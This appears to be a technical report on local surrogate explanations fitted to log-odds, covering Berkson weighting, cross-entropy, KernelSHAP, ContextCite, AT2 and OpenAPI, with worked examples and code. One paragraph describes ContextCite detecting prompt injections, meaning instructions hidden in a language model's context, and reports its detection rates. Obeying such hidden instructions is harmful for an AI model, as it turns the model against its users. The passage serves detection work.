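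Berkson had the same problem when every animal in a group survived, because the log-odds are then infinite and the weight is zero. Armitage and Allen report that he suggested fitting the line without that group, then giving the group a substitute value halfway between the fitted and observed rates. In the example, the fit without the zeros is 0.5 when the feature is off, so the substitute is 0.25 and the coefficient becomes 2.67. A simpler convention, Berkson's 2n-rule, replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2n) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2n).

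If the analyst clips the probabilities instead of using a substitute, the weighted coefficient is 2.22 at c = 10⁻³ and 2.20 at c = 10⁻⁶. The arbitrary choice of c barely changes the coefficient, but only because the copies with a predicted probability of 0 have almost no weight. The fit is close to what the analyst would get by deleting those copies, even though they include the largest effect of removing the feature.

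The weighting can also make an explanation less local. Suppose x has a probability of 0.99, and a copy of x with half its distinct words removed has a probability of 0.5. At LIME's default kernel width for text, their proximity weights are 1 and 0.50. Multiplying by p(1 − p) changes these to 0.0099 and 0.125, so the distant copy counts about 13 times as much as x.

For a deterministic classifier, the sampling argument for this weight does not hold, because ℓ(z) has no variance. The weight can still be reasonable, but only if the analyst cares more about copies near p = 0.5.

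### Cross-entropy on soft labels

The logistic regression that gave 3.30 minimises the cross-entropy. Write m = φ0 + φ·z for the surrogate's log-odds at a copy and q = sigmoid(m) for its probability. The loss is

L = −Σ π(z) · [p(z) ln q(z) + (1 − p(z)) ln(1 − q(z))]

At p = 0, a copy's term is −ln(1 − q), which is finite for any finite m. The formula doesn't use the black box's log-odds, so no clipping is needed.

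Substituting q = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) simplifies the loss for one copy to

h(m) = ln(1 + e^m) − p·m

Its first derivative is q − p, which is zero when the surrogate matches the black box. Its second derivative is q(1 − q), which equals p(1 − p) at that point. A second-order expansion around m = ℓ therefore gives the excess cross-entropy, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum:

h(m) − h(ℓ) ≈ ½p(1 − p) · (m − ℓ)²

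Apart from the factor of ½, this is Berkson's weighted squared error. So where the surrogate fits reasonably well, minimising cross-entropy is close to fitting the log-odds with less weight on the extremes. For example, if p = 0.9 and q = 0.85, the approximation gives 0.0096 and the exact excess is 0.0109.

The approximation is inaccurate when the black box's probability p is close to 0 or 1 and the surrogate's prediction q is far from it. For p = 0.999 and q = 0.9, it gives 0.011, while the exact excess is 0.100. This explains why the two methods disagree in the example. Berkson's weights depend on p, so they are zero at p = 0, while cross-entropy still penalizes the surrogate for predicting 0.25 there.

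Armitage and Allen mention a related warning from Berkson. As the number of test animals grows, minimum chi-square and maximum likelihood converge to the same answer if the assumed curve is right, but may not if it is wrong. Local surrogates are nearly always somewhat wrong, so the choice between these losses matters even with unlimited queries.

The loss has no closed-form minimum, but repeated weighted regressions find it quickly. From the current coefficients, compute m_i and q_i for each copy, then a working response and a working weight:

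u_i = m_i + (p_i − q_i) / (q_i(1 − q_i))

w_i = π(z_i) · q_i(1 − q_i)

The new coefficients are

φ_new = (ZWZᵀ)⁻¹ZWu

where W has the weights w_i on its diagonal and Z includes a row of ones for the intercept. This is the usual least-squares formula with u in place of the log-odds and W in place of the proximity weights. Each pass is one step of Newton's method. A starting value of zero for every coefficient works well in the example, where successive passes give 2.60, 3.18, 3.29 and 3.30. Armitage and Allen used the same step in hand calculations, on a slightly different scale.

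In Python, statsmodels accepts probabilities as the target of a logistic regression:

```python
import statsmodels.api as sm

fit = sm.GLM(p, sm.add_constant(Z), family=sm.families.Binomial(),
             var_weights=w).fit(cov_type="HC1")
```

As before, `Z` has one row per copy and `w` holds the proximity weights. Scikit-learn's logistic regression accepts only class labels, so each copy has to appear twice in the data, once with label 1 and weight π(z)p(z), and once with label 0 and weight π(z)(1 − p(z)). Its default ridge penalty also needs attention.

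### What each loss gives up

When the surrogate fits well, the losses differ mainly in how much they penalize the same small log-odds error at different probabilities. The table scales each loss's penalty to equal 1 at p = 0.5. The last column covers a sigmoid-bounded surrogate fitted with squared error in probability, where the penalty is proportional to [p(1 − p)]².

| p | Squared error in log-odds | Weighted by p(1 − p), or cross-entropy | Squared error in probability |
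|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.0016 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.0040 | 0.000016 |

Plain least squares on the log-odds is not robust, because one clipped value can outweigh many ordinary ones. But it can show which features raise a score that is already very high. It is the better choice for an analyst who wants to know how much evidence would have to be removed before a fraud detector's probability dropped from 0.9999, provided the classifier returns enough digits.

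Cross-entropy loses most of that detail because it treats all probabilities above 0.999 nearly alike. It also loses the guarantee of finite coefficients. If every copy without the feature in the example had p = 0, their average would be 0 and the coefficient would be infinite without clipping. The choice of clipping threshold would then matter as much as it does for least squares: the coefficient would be 9.10 at c = 10⁻³ and 16.01 at c = 10⁻⁶. Clipping has little effect in the original example only because the zeros share a feature value with larger probabilities.

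*Minimum Chi-Square, not Maximum Likelihood!* (Berkson, 1980) criticizes maximum likelihood with an example in which samples that carry different information all give an infinite estimate. A ridge penalty keeps the coefficients finite, but their size then depends on the penalty's strength, λ.

Statisticians have also compared the methods on data that follow a logistic curve. In *Maximum Likelihood and Minimum X² Estimates of the Logistic Function* (Berkson, 1955), minimum chi-square had lower variance than maximum likelihood in small samples but usually somewhat more bias. Al-Sarraf and Young, in *Properties of Estimators of Parameters in Logistic Regression Models*, found similar results in simulations. With a sample size of 25, the mean squared error of maximum likelihood for the intercept was up to 24% higher than that of weighted least squares on the log-odds. At 100, the difference was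 at most 5%.

The minimum logit chi-square estimator's advantage over maximum likelihood comes partly from how the comparison treats bias. Amemiya (1980), in *The n⁻²-Order Mean Squared Errors of the Maximum Likelihood and the Minimum Logit Chi-Square Estimator*, derived approximate mean squared errors that are smaller for maximum likelihood when both estimators are corrected for bias, though often by a negligible margin. Exact calculations in *Is the minimum chi-square estimator the winner in logit regression?* (1994) agree for Berkson's examples, provided zeros are handled with the 2n-rule.

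These comparisons don't help much in choosing a loss for a local surrogate, because they concern sampling noise in small experiments. An explainer usually has thousands of copies and no noise in the outputs. The gap between 2.20 and 3.30 in the example comes from the surrogate's lack of fit, which none of these studies were designed to measure.

### CE-CLIMAX

Nanavati and Prasad's second explainer, CE-CLIMAX, is a cross-entropy surrogate. In this report's notation, they print its objective as

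minimise Σ [p(z) ln q(z) + (1 − p(z)) ln(1 − q(z))], with q(z) = sigmoid(φ·z)

The formula is missing a minus sign. As printed, it falls without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, so minimising it would reward extreme predictions however wrong they were. This is almost certainly a printing error, but anyone who implements the formula has to restore the sign.

The paper states that CE-CLIMAX doesn't explicitly weight the copies by proximity, so the omission is deliberate. Its explanation is therefore local only to the extent that the copies lie near x. But for tabular data, it draws the copies from a normal distribution around x and widens the distribution until every class appears. An input far from the decision boundary therefore gets a large neighbourhood, in which distant copies count as much as nearby ones.

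The explainer then balances the classes. It either repeats copies from the rarer classes, or fits a mixture of normal distributions, one per class, and draws more copies from the components that have too few. As an optional last step, it removes some copies using influence functions, which estimate how much the fit would change without a given copy.

Balancing changes the coefficients unless the surrogate matches the black box exactly, in which case any set of weights would recover the same coefficients. Suppose half the copies in the one-feature example have the feature on, and a probability of 0.5 counts as a prediction of the class. Three quarters of the copies then belong to the class, and balancing triples the number of copies with p = 0. The average probability without the feature drops from 0.25 to 0.125, and the coefficient rises from 3.30 to 4.14.

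Like L-CLIMAX, CE-CLIMAX has no intercept, so in the example the copies without the feature have no influence on the coefficient, which is 2.197 with or without balancing. An analyst can keep the loss and add an intercept and proximity weights, as the statsmodels code does.

### When only labels come back

If the service returns only a class, every p(z) is 0 or 1. LIME's linear fit still works, and its coefficients describe how often copies get the label. A logistic regression fitted to the labels instead of soft labels also works, and is the natural replacement for the log-odds fit. The Python library ordinal_xai, which adapts LIME to ordered classes, offers logistic regression as one of its surrogates.

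Labels carry far less information, however. For example, a black box with log-odds of −4 + 3z1 + 2z2 returns label 1 only when both features are present. Least squares on the log-odds recovers the coefficients 3 and 2 from four queries. Swapping the features leaves the labels unchanged, so any fit to the labels with symmetric weights ranks the features equally. LIME's linear fit gives each a slope of 0.5 when the four combinations have equal weight. Logistic regression gives infinite slopes because a straight line separates the labels perfectly, and adding a ridge penalty makes the slopes finite and equal. If the log-odds were 1 + 3z1 + 2z2 instead, all four labels would be 1 and no method could rank the features from them.

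For features that vary continuously, a search for the decision boundary can recover more. Take x and a copy with the other label, query the midpoint, and keep the half of the segment whose ends have different labels. Twenty such queries locate the crossing to within a millionth of the original distance. With two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, the log-odds are zero there, so each crossing gives an equation

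φ0 + φ·z = 0

With d features, d boundary crossings in general position determine all the ratios between the coefficients, if the log-odds are linear near those crossings. The scale stays unknown, because doubling every coefficient does not move the boundary. The analyst can say that one feature matters 1.5 times as much as another, but not how confident the classifier is. The ratios also describe the classifier at the boundary, which may be some distance from x.

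Another option is to make, say, 100 slightly different versions of each copy, count how many get the label, and apply the half-count formula. The versions are drawn independently, so the variance formula and Berkson's weights apply as they do to counts of animals. But the resulting log-odds measure how much of the copy's surroundings lies on one side of the boundary. They therefore depend on how much random change the analyst chose, and may not resemble the classifier's own probabilities. The method also needs many queries, 500,000 for 5,000 copies.

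## Adapting the fit to Shapley values and to language-model responses

Two other explainers fit log-odds but replace the proximity weights. KernelSHAP uses weights that make the coefficients Shapley values. ContextCite, which explains language-model responses, gives every altered copy the same weight.

### Shapley values from a regression

If we start from an input with every feature removed and restore the features one at a time, the output changes by some amount when feature j returns. The Shapley value of feature j is the average of that change over all possible orders of restoring the features.

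The interaction example from the section on weighted least squares has log-odds of 1 + 3z1 + 2z2 − 2z1z2. Feature 1 adds 3 if it returns first and 1 if it returns second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Feature 2 adds 2 if it returns first and 0 if it returns second, so its Shapley value is 1. The two values sum to 3, the difference between the log-odds at x, which are 4, and at the empty input, which are 1.

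Averaging over orders directly is slow, because d features have 2^d subsets. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression returns the same values if it has no penalty and uses the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where s is the number of features that z keeps and C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. They call the method KernelSHAP. They also prove that Shapley values are the only coefficients with three properties. The coefficients and the baseline add up to the explained output, a feature absent from x gets zero, and a feature's coefficient never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

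With ten features, this weight is 0.1 for a copy that lacks one feature, 0.0014 for a copy that keeps five, and 0.1 again for a copy that keeps only one. The most distant copies count as much as the nearest, so the weight does not measure proximity, and the surrogate describes the whole range between the empty input and x.

At s = 0 and s = d the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats these two cases as hard constraints:

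φ0 = v(0) and φ0 + φ1 + … + φd = v(1)

Here v(z) is the output being explained, **0** is the row with every feature removed and **1** is the row for x. The feature coefficients must therefore sum to the explained output minus the baseline. A program can also approximate the constraints with a very large weight, and *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, suggests 10⁶.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, solve the constrained problem exactly. Let A be the weighted average of zzᵀ over the remaining subsets, and b the weighted average of z·[v(z) − v(0)]. Then

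φ = A⁻¹b − A⁻¹1 · (1ᵀA⁻¹b − [v(1) − v(0)]) / (1ᵀA⁻¹1)

where a 1 next to a matrix is a column of ones. The first term is ordinary weighted least squares with the intercept fixed at v(0). The second term removes whatever the coefficients have in excess of the permitted sum. In the example, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain, with equal weights. Least squares gives 3 and 2, which exceed the permitted sum of 3 by 2, so the formula takes 1 from each and returns the Shapley values of 2 and 1.

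The proximity-weighted fit gave 1.667 and 0.667 and missed the log-odds at x by 0.222. The Shapley fit is exact at x and at the empty input but misses the log-odds at each of the other two copies by 1. Requiring an exact fit at those two inputs moves the error to the other copies without reducing it.

They also make the probability at x unusually important. If the black box returns exactly 1 there, the sum of the coefficients depends on the clipping constant. If x is the only copy that needs clipping, each tenfold reduction in the constant adds 2.30/d to every coefficient, because v(1) has weight 1/d in each Shapley value.

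With more than about 20 features, querying every subset is rarely practical. KernelSHAP then draws subsets with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits the linear model to them without further weighting. Covert and Lee repeated the explanation of one census-income prediction 250 times and found that nearly all the error came from sampling variance rather than bias. They also derived an unbiased version, which uses the exact A, but its variance was higher and they recommend the original. Their most useful addition is to pair each subset with its complement, so that every feature is present in exactly half the copies, which made the estimates more precise for the same number of queries.

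### The logit link and the order of averaging

Most classifiers can't accept an input with a missing column, so KernelSHAP usually fills the gaps with values from a set of background rows and takes v(z) to be the average output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the method is only as correct as this value function.

SHAP, the Python library that implements KernelSHAP, has a `link` setting that can be "identity" or "logit". With the logit link, the baseline and coefficients add up to the log-odds of the explained probability. The documentation of Alibi, another Python library, prints an example with four features:

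0.7446 + 0.8340 + 0.1200 − 0.0798 + 0.6176 = 2.2364

The first number is the baseline and the last is the prediction. They correspond to probabilities of 0.678 and 0.903, but the four contributions add up only in log-odds.

With more than one background row, the baseline depends on whether we average the probabilities and then take the logit, or average the rows' log-odds. Suppose the background has two rows, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99. The average probability is 0.745, which has log-odds of 1.07. The separate log-odds are 0 and 4.60, which average 2.30. If x has a probability of 0.9, its log-odds of 2.20 are above the first baseline and slightly below the second, so the coefficients must sum to +1.13 with the first and −0.10 with the second.

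The natural reading of a link function is that it acts on v(z), which would put the averaging first. A user can check what the installed version does with a model that simply returns its input:

```python
import numpy as np
import shap

background = np.array([[0.5], [0.99]])
explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(lambda X: X[:, 0], background, link="logit")
print(explainer.expected_value)
```

If the result is 1.07, the library averages first. If it is 2.30, the library takes the logit first. To make sure the logit comes first, the user can pass a function that returns log-odds and keep the identity link.

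Averaging the probabilities before taking logarithms prevents a few background rows with a probability of 0 from making the result infinite. The soft-label regression in the section on extreme probabilities also averages first.

Its disadvantage is that it creates interactions in models that have none. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value at x and its background mean. Take a logistic regression with ℓ = u1 + u2, where u1 and u2 are numerical features. The input x being explained is (0, 2), and the background rows are (0, 0) and (4.595, 0), which again have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99.

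| Order | Baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Log-odds at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit first | 2.30 | −2.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average first | 1.07 | −0.91 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

An analyst can test KernelSHAP on a logistic regression by taking the logit before averaging over the background rows, which recovers the linear formula. Averaging first does not recover it, even though the log-odds are exactly linear, unless there is only one background row.

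### ContextCite

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Users often supply documents along with a question, and this extra text is the context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, fit a log-odds surrogate to find which parts of the context led the model to its response:

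1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random subset in which each sentence stays with probability ½.
3. Give the model only those sentences and the question, and compute the probability p(z) of the original response. The model doesn't write a new one.
4. Convert p(z) to log-odds.
5. Repeat for n subsets, fit a linear model with the lasso, and use its coefficients as the sentences' scores.

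The method requires a model that returns the probability of a given text. To explain one statement within the response, it uses the probability of that statement given the text before it. The same queries work for every statement, so explaining a second one takes almost no extra computation.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly LIME with a uniform kernel. The lack of proximity weights has a large effect when the context is long. Their main example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, has a context of 98 sentences. A random subset keeps 49 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the fit uses no subsets close to the full context. The surrogate describes what happens with about half the context missing, and its prediction for the full context is an extrapolation.

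That example used only 32 subsets, or ablations, to fit 98 coefficients. Ordinary least squares would have no unique solution, but the lasso can find one because few sentences matter. In the Antarctica example, two sentences mattered, and their effects on the log-odds were nearly additive. In theory, the number of ablations needs to grow with k·ln d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total number of sentences. Going from 98 sentences to 872, the longest context in the data, raises ln d by less than 50%.

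The lasso's penalty is α = 0.01 throughout. In scikit-learn's lasso, with many ablations, this shrinks each coefficient towards zero by about 0.04 log-odds. Most scores are far larger, so the penalty mainly removes sentences that have almost no effect.

The main tests used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: CNN DailyMail (news summaries, 32 sentences per context on average), Hotpot QA (questions that need several documents, 42 sentences) and TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article, 166 sentences). Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with four other ways of scoring sentences:

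- the fall in log-probability when one sentence is removed (leave-one-out);
- the model's average attention to the sentence;
- the size of the response's gradient with respect to the sentence;
- the similarity in meaning between the sentence and the response.

One measure was how far the log-probability of the response fell when the one, three or five top-scoring sentences were removed. The other was the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities on random subsets. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four alternatives, and more ablations could improve it further. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. The first measure is more reassuring because it starts from the full context, which isn't used to fit the surrogate. Tests on Mistral-7B and smaller-scale tests on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

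ContextCite's rank correlations were lower when the sources were individual words rather than sentences, though it still matched or beat the alternatives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement may depend on many words, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

ContextCite also uses the scores to find prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in the context. The main text says that the method ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time for both handwritten and automatically optimised attacks. The appendix, however, gives rates of 90% for 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% for 22 optimised attacks on the same model, and 99% for 91 optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B. The rate for handwritten attacks is therefore below 95%, and the combined rate for optimised attacks is above 95% only because most of them were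 on Llama-3-8B.

### Log-odds of a long response

Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because a linear function can take values outside the 0-to-1 range of probabilities. They did not compare log-odds with untransformed probabilities in the main text or the appendices, so ContextCite's results don't show how much the choice contributes.

For a long response, the log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability, because

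ℓ = ln p − ln(1 − p)

and the last term vanishes as p approaches zero. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give p = 0.0115, a log-probability of −4.46 and log-odds of −4.45. A short, confident answer is different. Three tokens at 0.99 each have a log-probability of −0.03 and log-odds of 3.49.

For long responses, the logarithm is the useful part of the transformation because it turns a product of token probabilities into a sum. If a sentence makes each of ten tokens twice as likely, it multiplies the probability of the response by 1,024 but adds only 6.9 to its logarithm.

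A sentence's score tends to grow with the number of tokens that depend on it. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the top sentence for part of a news summary full of names and figures scores 34.3, while the top sentence for an answer about a musician scores 1.82. The first sentence doesn't necessarily matter more to its response, so scores are comparable only within one statement.

In a third example, about the party of an Australian politician, the top score is only 0.04. The model may have learned the answer in training, in which case the context made little difference. Scores can also be low because a statement follows from earlier text in the response. After "He was born in 1990", for example, ContextCite may find no source in the context for "He is 34 years old".

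An implementation should work from log-probabilities, because very small probabilities round to zero. Five hundred tokens at 0.8 have a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹, too small for single precision. This function avoids the problem:

```python
def log_odds_from_log_prob(lp):
    return lp - np.log(-np.expm1(lp))
```

Here `-np.expm1(lp)` computes 1 − p accurately even when p is close to 1.

### When several sentences state the same fact

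Without a penalty, a fit with equal weights gives each sentence a coefficient that approaches the simple average of the effect of adding that sentence to each subset of the other sentences. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. It differs from the Shapley value most clearly when the context repeats itself.

Suppose k sentences state the same fact. The log-odds of the response are 4 if at least one of them remains and −2 if none does.

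| Sentences with the fact (k) | Leave-one-out | Equal weights | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.375 | 1.2 |

When two or more sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out gives each of them a score of zero. With k such sentences, a fit with equal weights gives each one 6/2^(k−1), because removing a sentence has an effect only when the random draw has also removed all the others. Shapley values divide the full effect of 6 equally, so each sentence gets 6/k. Cohen-Wang and colleagues identify repeated information as a likely cause of failure for their linear surrogate, and suggest checking the surrogate on ablations that were not used to fit it.

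The Shapley weights nevertheless did worse in a direct comparison, in which the lasso was fitted with KernelSHAP's weights, using the SHAP library, and the top-scoring sentences were removed. The equal-weight version consistently found sentences with a larger effect, especially when there were few ablations. A likely reason is that KernelSHAP uses many queries on extreme subsets. With 98 sentences, its weights put 45% of the draws on subsets that keep or remove at most five sentences. Such a subset gives little information about most of the sentences, while an even split compares all of them at once. The result favours equal weights for finding important sentences with few queries, but it doesn't test how accurately either method estimates Shapley values.

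### AttriBoT and AT2

Later work mainly tries to reduce the amount of computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the queries can run in parallel.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) returns to leave-one-out and speeds it up by reusing computations that the queries share, discarding whole paragraphs before scoring sentences, and replacing the large model with a smaller one from the same family. On Hotpot QA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one.

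The combined method was sometimes more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out. On three question-answering datasets, it matched ContextCite's faithfulness with orders of magnitude less computation. However, Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well each method recovered the sentences with the highest leave-one-out scores. This test puts ContextCite at a disadvantage because it estimates a different quantity, as the table of repeated facts shows.

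One check supports the linear model itself. On Hotpot QA, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. This suggests that effects on the log-probability are close to additive in that dataset, although a high correlation doesn't prove that the two quantities are equal.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) keeps the log-odds target but avoids fitting a new surrogate for each response. A language model has many attention heads, components that assign weights to earlier tokens as the model writes. The paper's method, AT2, learns one coefficient per head. It scores a sentence by multiplying the attention the sentence receives from each head by that head's coefficient and adding the results. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 queries. After that, a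 new explanation takes less than half the time of a single query. AT2 therefore takes less total computation than a ContextCite-style fit with 32 ablations per response once there are more than about 2,000 responses to explain.

The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, with 400 examples per dataset. For the reasoning model, the sources included the intermediate steps it writes before answering. AT2 performed about as well as log-odds surrogates fitted on many ablations, and better than average attention or gradients. Using AT2's scores to remove irrelevant passages from Hotpot QA contexts before asking the question again also helped more than using scores from a 32-ablation surrogate.

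AT2's scores are not in log-odds units, however. Its training maximises the correlation between the summed scores and the log-odds, and doubling all the scores doesn't change that correlation. The scores can rank sentences, but a score of 2 doesn't mean that a sentence adds 2 to the log-odds. An analyst who needs the size of the effect still has to fit a surrogate to the specific response, or remove the sentence and measure the change.

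## Judging in advance whether the surrogate can be faithful

Some classifiers have log-odds that are exactly linear around almost every input, so a linear model can reproduce them locally without error. For other classifiers, a hundred queries are enough to show that no linear surrogate will fit well in the chosen neighbourhood.

### Exact recovery in a piecewise linear network

As the section on choosing the output described, Cong and colleagues make use of the linear regions of ReLU networks, where the pairwise log-odds have d + 1 unknowns for d numerical features. Their method, OpenAPI, gets one equation from each query:

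φ0 + φ·z = ln(p_a(z)/p_b(z))

In principle, x and d other points are enough to determine the linear model. If the method draws those points uniformly from a cube around x, the equations have exactly one solution with probability 1. They fail to have exactly one only if all d + 1 points lie on one hyperplane (a line in two dimensions).

Finding a solution doesn't show that the points all come from one region, because d + 1 such equations have a solution even when the points come from several. Cong and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that if even one point comes from a region with different coefficients, the solution is wrong for at least one pair of classes with probability 1.

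OpenAPI queries one more point than it needs to solve for the linear model, and uses the extra equation to check the solution. Cong and colleagues prove that a solution to all d + 2 equations is exact with probability 1 (Theorem 2). Their proof leaves out one equation at a time, and the other d + 1 fix the solution. If the left-out point came from a region with different coefficients, its equation would hold only where the two linear functions are equal. That set has no volume, so a random point almost never lands in it.

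Suppose a network has one feature u, its log-odds equal u when u is below 1 and 3u − 2 when u is above 1, and x is at 0.8. If the first two random points are 1.4 and 0.3, the log-odds at 0.8 and 1.4 are 0.8 and 2.2. The line through them has slope 2.33, although the true slopes are 1 and 3. At 0.3 this line gives −0.37 but the network gives 0.3, so the line doesn't fit. OpenAPI then halves the interval and draws two new points, say 0.6 and 0.9. These points and x all lie on a line with slope 1, so the method stops.

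The halving is necessary because nobody can know the size of x's region beforehand. An input can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, and a large network can have regions of almost no volume. Each round needs d + 1 new queries, or 785 for a 28-by-28-pixel image.

Networks with smooth units such as sigmoid, tanh or GELU have no exactly linear regions, and neither do language models built on attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so the extra equation never holds exactly. A program that accepts small errors will eventually stop and return roughly the gradient of the log-odds at x, but Theorem 2 does not guarantee that result.

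An ordinary tree ensemble is constant within each cell of its inputs. Once the cube fits inside a cell, every query returns the same probability and every slope is zero, which is correct for that cell but useless as an explanation. (The trees in Cong and colleagues' tests had a logistic regression in each leaf, so they did have slopes.)

Rounded outputs cause a more misleading failure. In a large cube, rounding errors make the equations inconsistent, but in a small one all the rounded outputs are identical, so the extra equation holds and OpenAPI returns slopes of zero as if they were exact.

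### Six conditions for a good approximation

On/off features also rule out exact recovery, because deleting a word can move the input across many regions at once. For such features, and for smooth networks and forests, the surrogate can only approximate the classifier. How well it can do so depends on six conditions.

| Condition | What breaks when it fails |
|---|---|
| The log-odds are nearly linear over the neighbourhood | The coefficients average slopes that differ from place to place |
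| The features don't interact strongly | A coefficient's size, and even its sign, depends on the neighbourhood |
| The interpretable features capture what the classifier uses | A real effect disappears into the residuals |
| The classifier's behaviour on the copies is relevant | The coefficients describe inputs that nobody will submit |
| The queries are numerous and varied enough | The fit can't separate the features' effects, and misfit stays hidden |
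| The probabilities are accurate | Rounding or noise hides real effects or creates false ones |

### Curvature and the width of the neighbourhood

Suppose the classifier is smooth, the features are numerical, and the surrogate is fitted to equally weighted copies z = x + u, where the components of u are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation h. Across the copies, each feature then has variance h² and is uncorrelated with the others, so its least-squares slope is E[u_j·ℓ(x + u)]/h².

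The normal density g has the derivative ∂g/∂u_j = −u_j·g/h². Integrating by parts therefore gives E[u_j·ℓ(x + u)] = h²·E[∂ℓ/∂u_j], and the slopes are

φ* = E[∇ℓ(x + u)]

The surrogate's slope is the average gradient of the log-odds over the neighbourhood. This follows from Stein's lemma, which Han and colleagues also use to show that a version of LIME with Gaussian perturbations has the same target as SmoothGrad, a method that averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of the input.

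The average can differ from the gradient at x. If ℓ = u³ and x = 0, the classifier is flat at x, but the surrogate's slope is 3h².

To estimate the fit, expand the log-odds to second order:

ℓ(x + u) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ·u + ½uᵀHu

The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries measure the curvature along single features, and its off-diagonal entries measure interactions. The linear term has variance h²‖∇ℓ‖². If we rotate the axes so that H becomes diagonal, with entries e_k, the quadratic term is a sum of terms ½e_k·u_k², each with variance ½h⁴e_k². The variance of the quadratic term is therefore ½h⁴‖H‖², where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

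The linear and quadratic terms are uncorrelated, because the odd moments of a centred normal distribution are zero. No slope can therefore reproduce any part of the quadratic term. Only its average goes into the intercept, which shifts the surrogate's prediction at x by half of h² times the sum of H's diagonal. The share of variance that the surrogate explains is

R² ≈ 1 / (1 + h²‖H‖² / (2‖∇ℓ‖²))

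The width h must be at most about 0.47‖∇ℓ‖/‖H‖ for the surrogate to reach an R² of at least 0.9. At a peak of the log-odds, the gradient is zero, so a linear surrogate explains almost nothing at any width.

The next table gives the formula's result for ℓ = 1 + 3u1 + 2u2 − 2u1u2, now with numerical features. The result is exact because ℓ is quadratic.

| Input x | Gradient at x | R², h = 0.25 | R², h = 0.5 | R², h = 1 |
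|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 2) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The interaction is the same everywhere, but it matters more at (1, 1), where the slopes are small. A width that suits one input may therefore be far too large for another input to the same classifier.

Many weak interactions can also add up. If every slope equals g and every entry of H equals k, the fraction in the denominator is h²·d·k²/(2g²), where d is the number of features. The permitted width then shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, whereas LIME's default kernel for tables widens in proportion to √d.

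An analyst usually can't compute H for a black box, but can measure its effect by querying both x + u and x − u for each of many random u. If the function is linear, the two outputs have the same average for every pair, so any variation in that average is error that no linear surrogate can remove.

```python
U = h * np.random.standard_normal((50, len(x)))
plus, minus = log_odds(x + U), log_odds(x - U)
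odd, even = (plus - minus) / 2, (plus + minus) / 2
ceiling = np.mean(odd**2) / (np.mean(odd**2) + np.var(even))
```

These 100 queries give an estimated upper limit on R² that holds for any function, however large h is. The actual R² can be lower, because a function like u³ passes this check but isn't linear. If each on/off feature is kept with probability ½, the analyst can pair each copy with its complement, which keeps exactly the features the copy lacks.

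### Which scale is straighter

The same curvature argument shows whether a linear model suits log-odds or probabilities better near x. Differentiating ∇p = p(1 − p)∇ℓ once more gives the Hessian of p:

p(1 − p) · [H + (1 − 2p)∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ]

Here ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ is the table of products of the slopes. R² depends on the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient. On the probability scale the factor p(1 − p) cancels from this ratio, so the comparison is between ‖H‖ and ‖H + (1 − 2p)∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ‖. The square of the second norm is

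‖H‖² + 2(1 − 2p)·∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ + (1 − 2p)²‖∇ℓ‖⁴

The log-odds are straighter when the last two terms have a positive sum. Let

κ = ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ / ‖∇ℓ‖⁴

which measures how much the log-odds bend in the direction in which they rise fastest. If the log-odds are linear, κ is 0. If the probability is linear, κ is 2p − 1. The log-odds are the straighter scale exactly when κ is closer to 0 than to 2p − 1.

At p = 0.9, the dividing line is κ = 0.4. For a single feature whose log-odds have a slope of 1 and a second derivative of 0.2, the ratio of curvature to slope is 0.2 for log-odds and 0.6 for probability. If the second derivative is 0.6 instead, the ratio is 0.6 for log-odds and 0.2 for probability. At p = 0.5, the two scales are equally straight to second order, so the choice of scale matters mainly for confident predictions.

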